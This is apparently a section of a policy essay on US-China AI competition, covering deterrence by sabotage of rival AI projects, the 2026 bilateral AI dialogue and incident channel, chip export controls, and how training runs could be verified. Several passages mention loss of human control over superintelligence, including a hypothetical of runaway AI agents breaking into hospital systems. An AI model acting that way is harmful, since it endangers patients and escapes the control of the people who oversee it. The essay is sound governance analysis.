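Root's less hopeful result can hold under different assumptions. Repeated interaction supports cooperation when a country can punish cheating next year as easily as today. But if a rival's growth this year makes it harder to resist next year, each country has a reason to hold the other back now.

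### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no major power would let a rival gain control of the world through AI, and that each could sabotage a project that seemed about to do so. A state might start by spying on the project, then disrupt training with covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort attack the data centre or its power supply. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to take control. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought the major powers were already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggested that states build large data centres away from cities, allow some inspection and spell out how they would escalate.

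The proposal is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 1 by accelerating alone. If successful sabotage would reduce its payoff by 4, a 25 per cent chance of success is enough to deter the country.

But the threat of sabotage must be credible. The country left behind gets 3, and would get 6 if sabotage restored the balance, so an attack with a 25 per cent chance of success adds 0.75 to its expected payoff. If the attack also carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that would lower its payoff by 50, that risk subtracts 1, and the country does better not to attack. Its rival can work this out too, and so has little reason to believe the threat. Covert attacks carry less risk of war, but the damage may be easier to repair.

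Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act before its rival's AI project succeeds. Sabotage works best against a project that is large, visible and in one place. A state that spreads its training across many sites, or keeps copies of a finished model elsewhere, may lose only a few weeks in an attack, and progress in algorithms is even harder to destroy.

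The most serious objection is that states may not know when to attack, because an ordinary commercial training run and a bid for dominance may look the same from outside. States that attack too readily end up in Root's equilibrium, where sabotage is routine and both sides are poorer, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to stop a rival. A state that expects an attack also has a reason to hide its project and hurry, or to strike first. These problems make sabotage a poor substitute for agreed limits, though fear of it could give states a reason to negotiate them.

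Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, the countries' lead trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, set up the dialogue and held a first session, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

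At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming the channel in almost the same words. The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

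The U.S.-China channel for AI alerts is often compared to the Cold War hotline. Yet by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). One expert warned that without shared criteria, either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If one country's runaway AI agents broke into the other's hospital systems, a prompt and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. That would benefit both governments even if they kept racing to develop AI, so the channel requires much less trust than a pause in development does.

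Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is compatible with developing it quickly. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), but Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

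A day after that summit ended, Trump changed his tone, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

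Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced AI models before release, but he also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods wouldn't limit what either country builds, but they could help the two countries agree about the danger, which matters in every model above.

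### Export controls

While the talks continued, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

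China's foreign ministry called American export controls "economic coercion". Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping China even the older chips it was licensed to sell there. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, but acknowledged that China would then make its own.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, such controls have mixed effects because a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. As the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 88 per cent, the minimum harm from losing control at which the laggard will join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Controls could still help if the United States offered to relax them in return for verified limits, because China would then gain something immediately by accepting, which would be worth more than a promise to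 relax them later.

### What can one state check about another?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint needs reliable verification, but do not design a system for it. Large data centres are the easiest part to check. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply, would take about 32,000 H100 chips three months running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Those chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment such a site needs.

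The same data center can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and satellite images can't show which it is doing. A state could therefore break a pause on training without building anything new. Energy use and heat offer clues to what the chips are doing but don't prove it.

The new export rule gives American officials another source of information, because it requires data centres abroad to check who owns the companies that rent their chips. At the rule's threshold, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, so the checks should catch customers well before they could train a model of that size. However, the checks don't cover data centres inside China, and they give Beijing no information about American ones.

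Checking what a data centre computes would require cooperation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record traces of the model they are training. Inspectors could then ask the developer for its training records and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results match. They would also need a reliable count of each country's chips, since a hidden cluster would leave them no records to examine. None of the terms Washington and Beijing have published provides for such inspections.

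Better algorithms will make verification harder. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years about 3,600 chips could do the work of the 32,000, and a site of that size is much easier to hide. A limit on computing power would have to keep falling, and would eventually cover many ordinary businesses. Embedded evaluators could look for algorithmic progress directly, but a government would have to give a rival's inspectors access to some of its most valuable secrets.

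### Which of Fearon's obstacles remain

Verification would reduce the problem of private information but not remove it. Inspectors might count chips, but they couldn't measure how much a government fears losing control. A very fearful government would accept a pause on poor terms, so it has a reason to hide its fear. One that wants its rival to stop has a reason to sound alarmed. Trump's remarks in September and November could reflect a change of mind, a bargaining position or neither.

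Indivisible stakes seem to be a smaller obstacle. States can divide computing power, access to models and the profits from them. Military supremacy is much harder to share, but a promise that the loser would be safe and prosperous could make winning less important. In Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states, from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

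That promise faces the commitment problem. A state that wins a decisive lead could take back whatever it offered, and its rival knows this before the race begins. The same problem applies to a pause that leaves one side better placed to resume. Democracies face a version of it at every election, because a new government may not want to keep its predecessor's bargain.

Short, renewable limits would reduce what either state risks at each step. For example, both could open a few data centres to inspectors and keep training runs there below an agreed size for three months, then extend the limits if the inspections went well. A state that cheated would gain at most a few months of larger training runs at those sites. But the limits would not slow either country much until they covered most of its chips, and by then each would again be trusting the other with a large part of its security.
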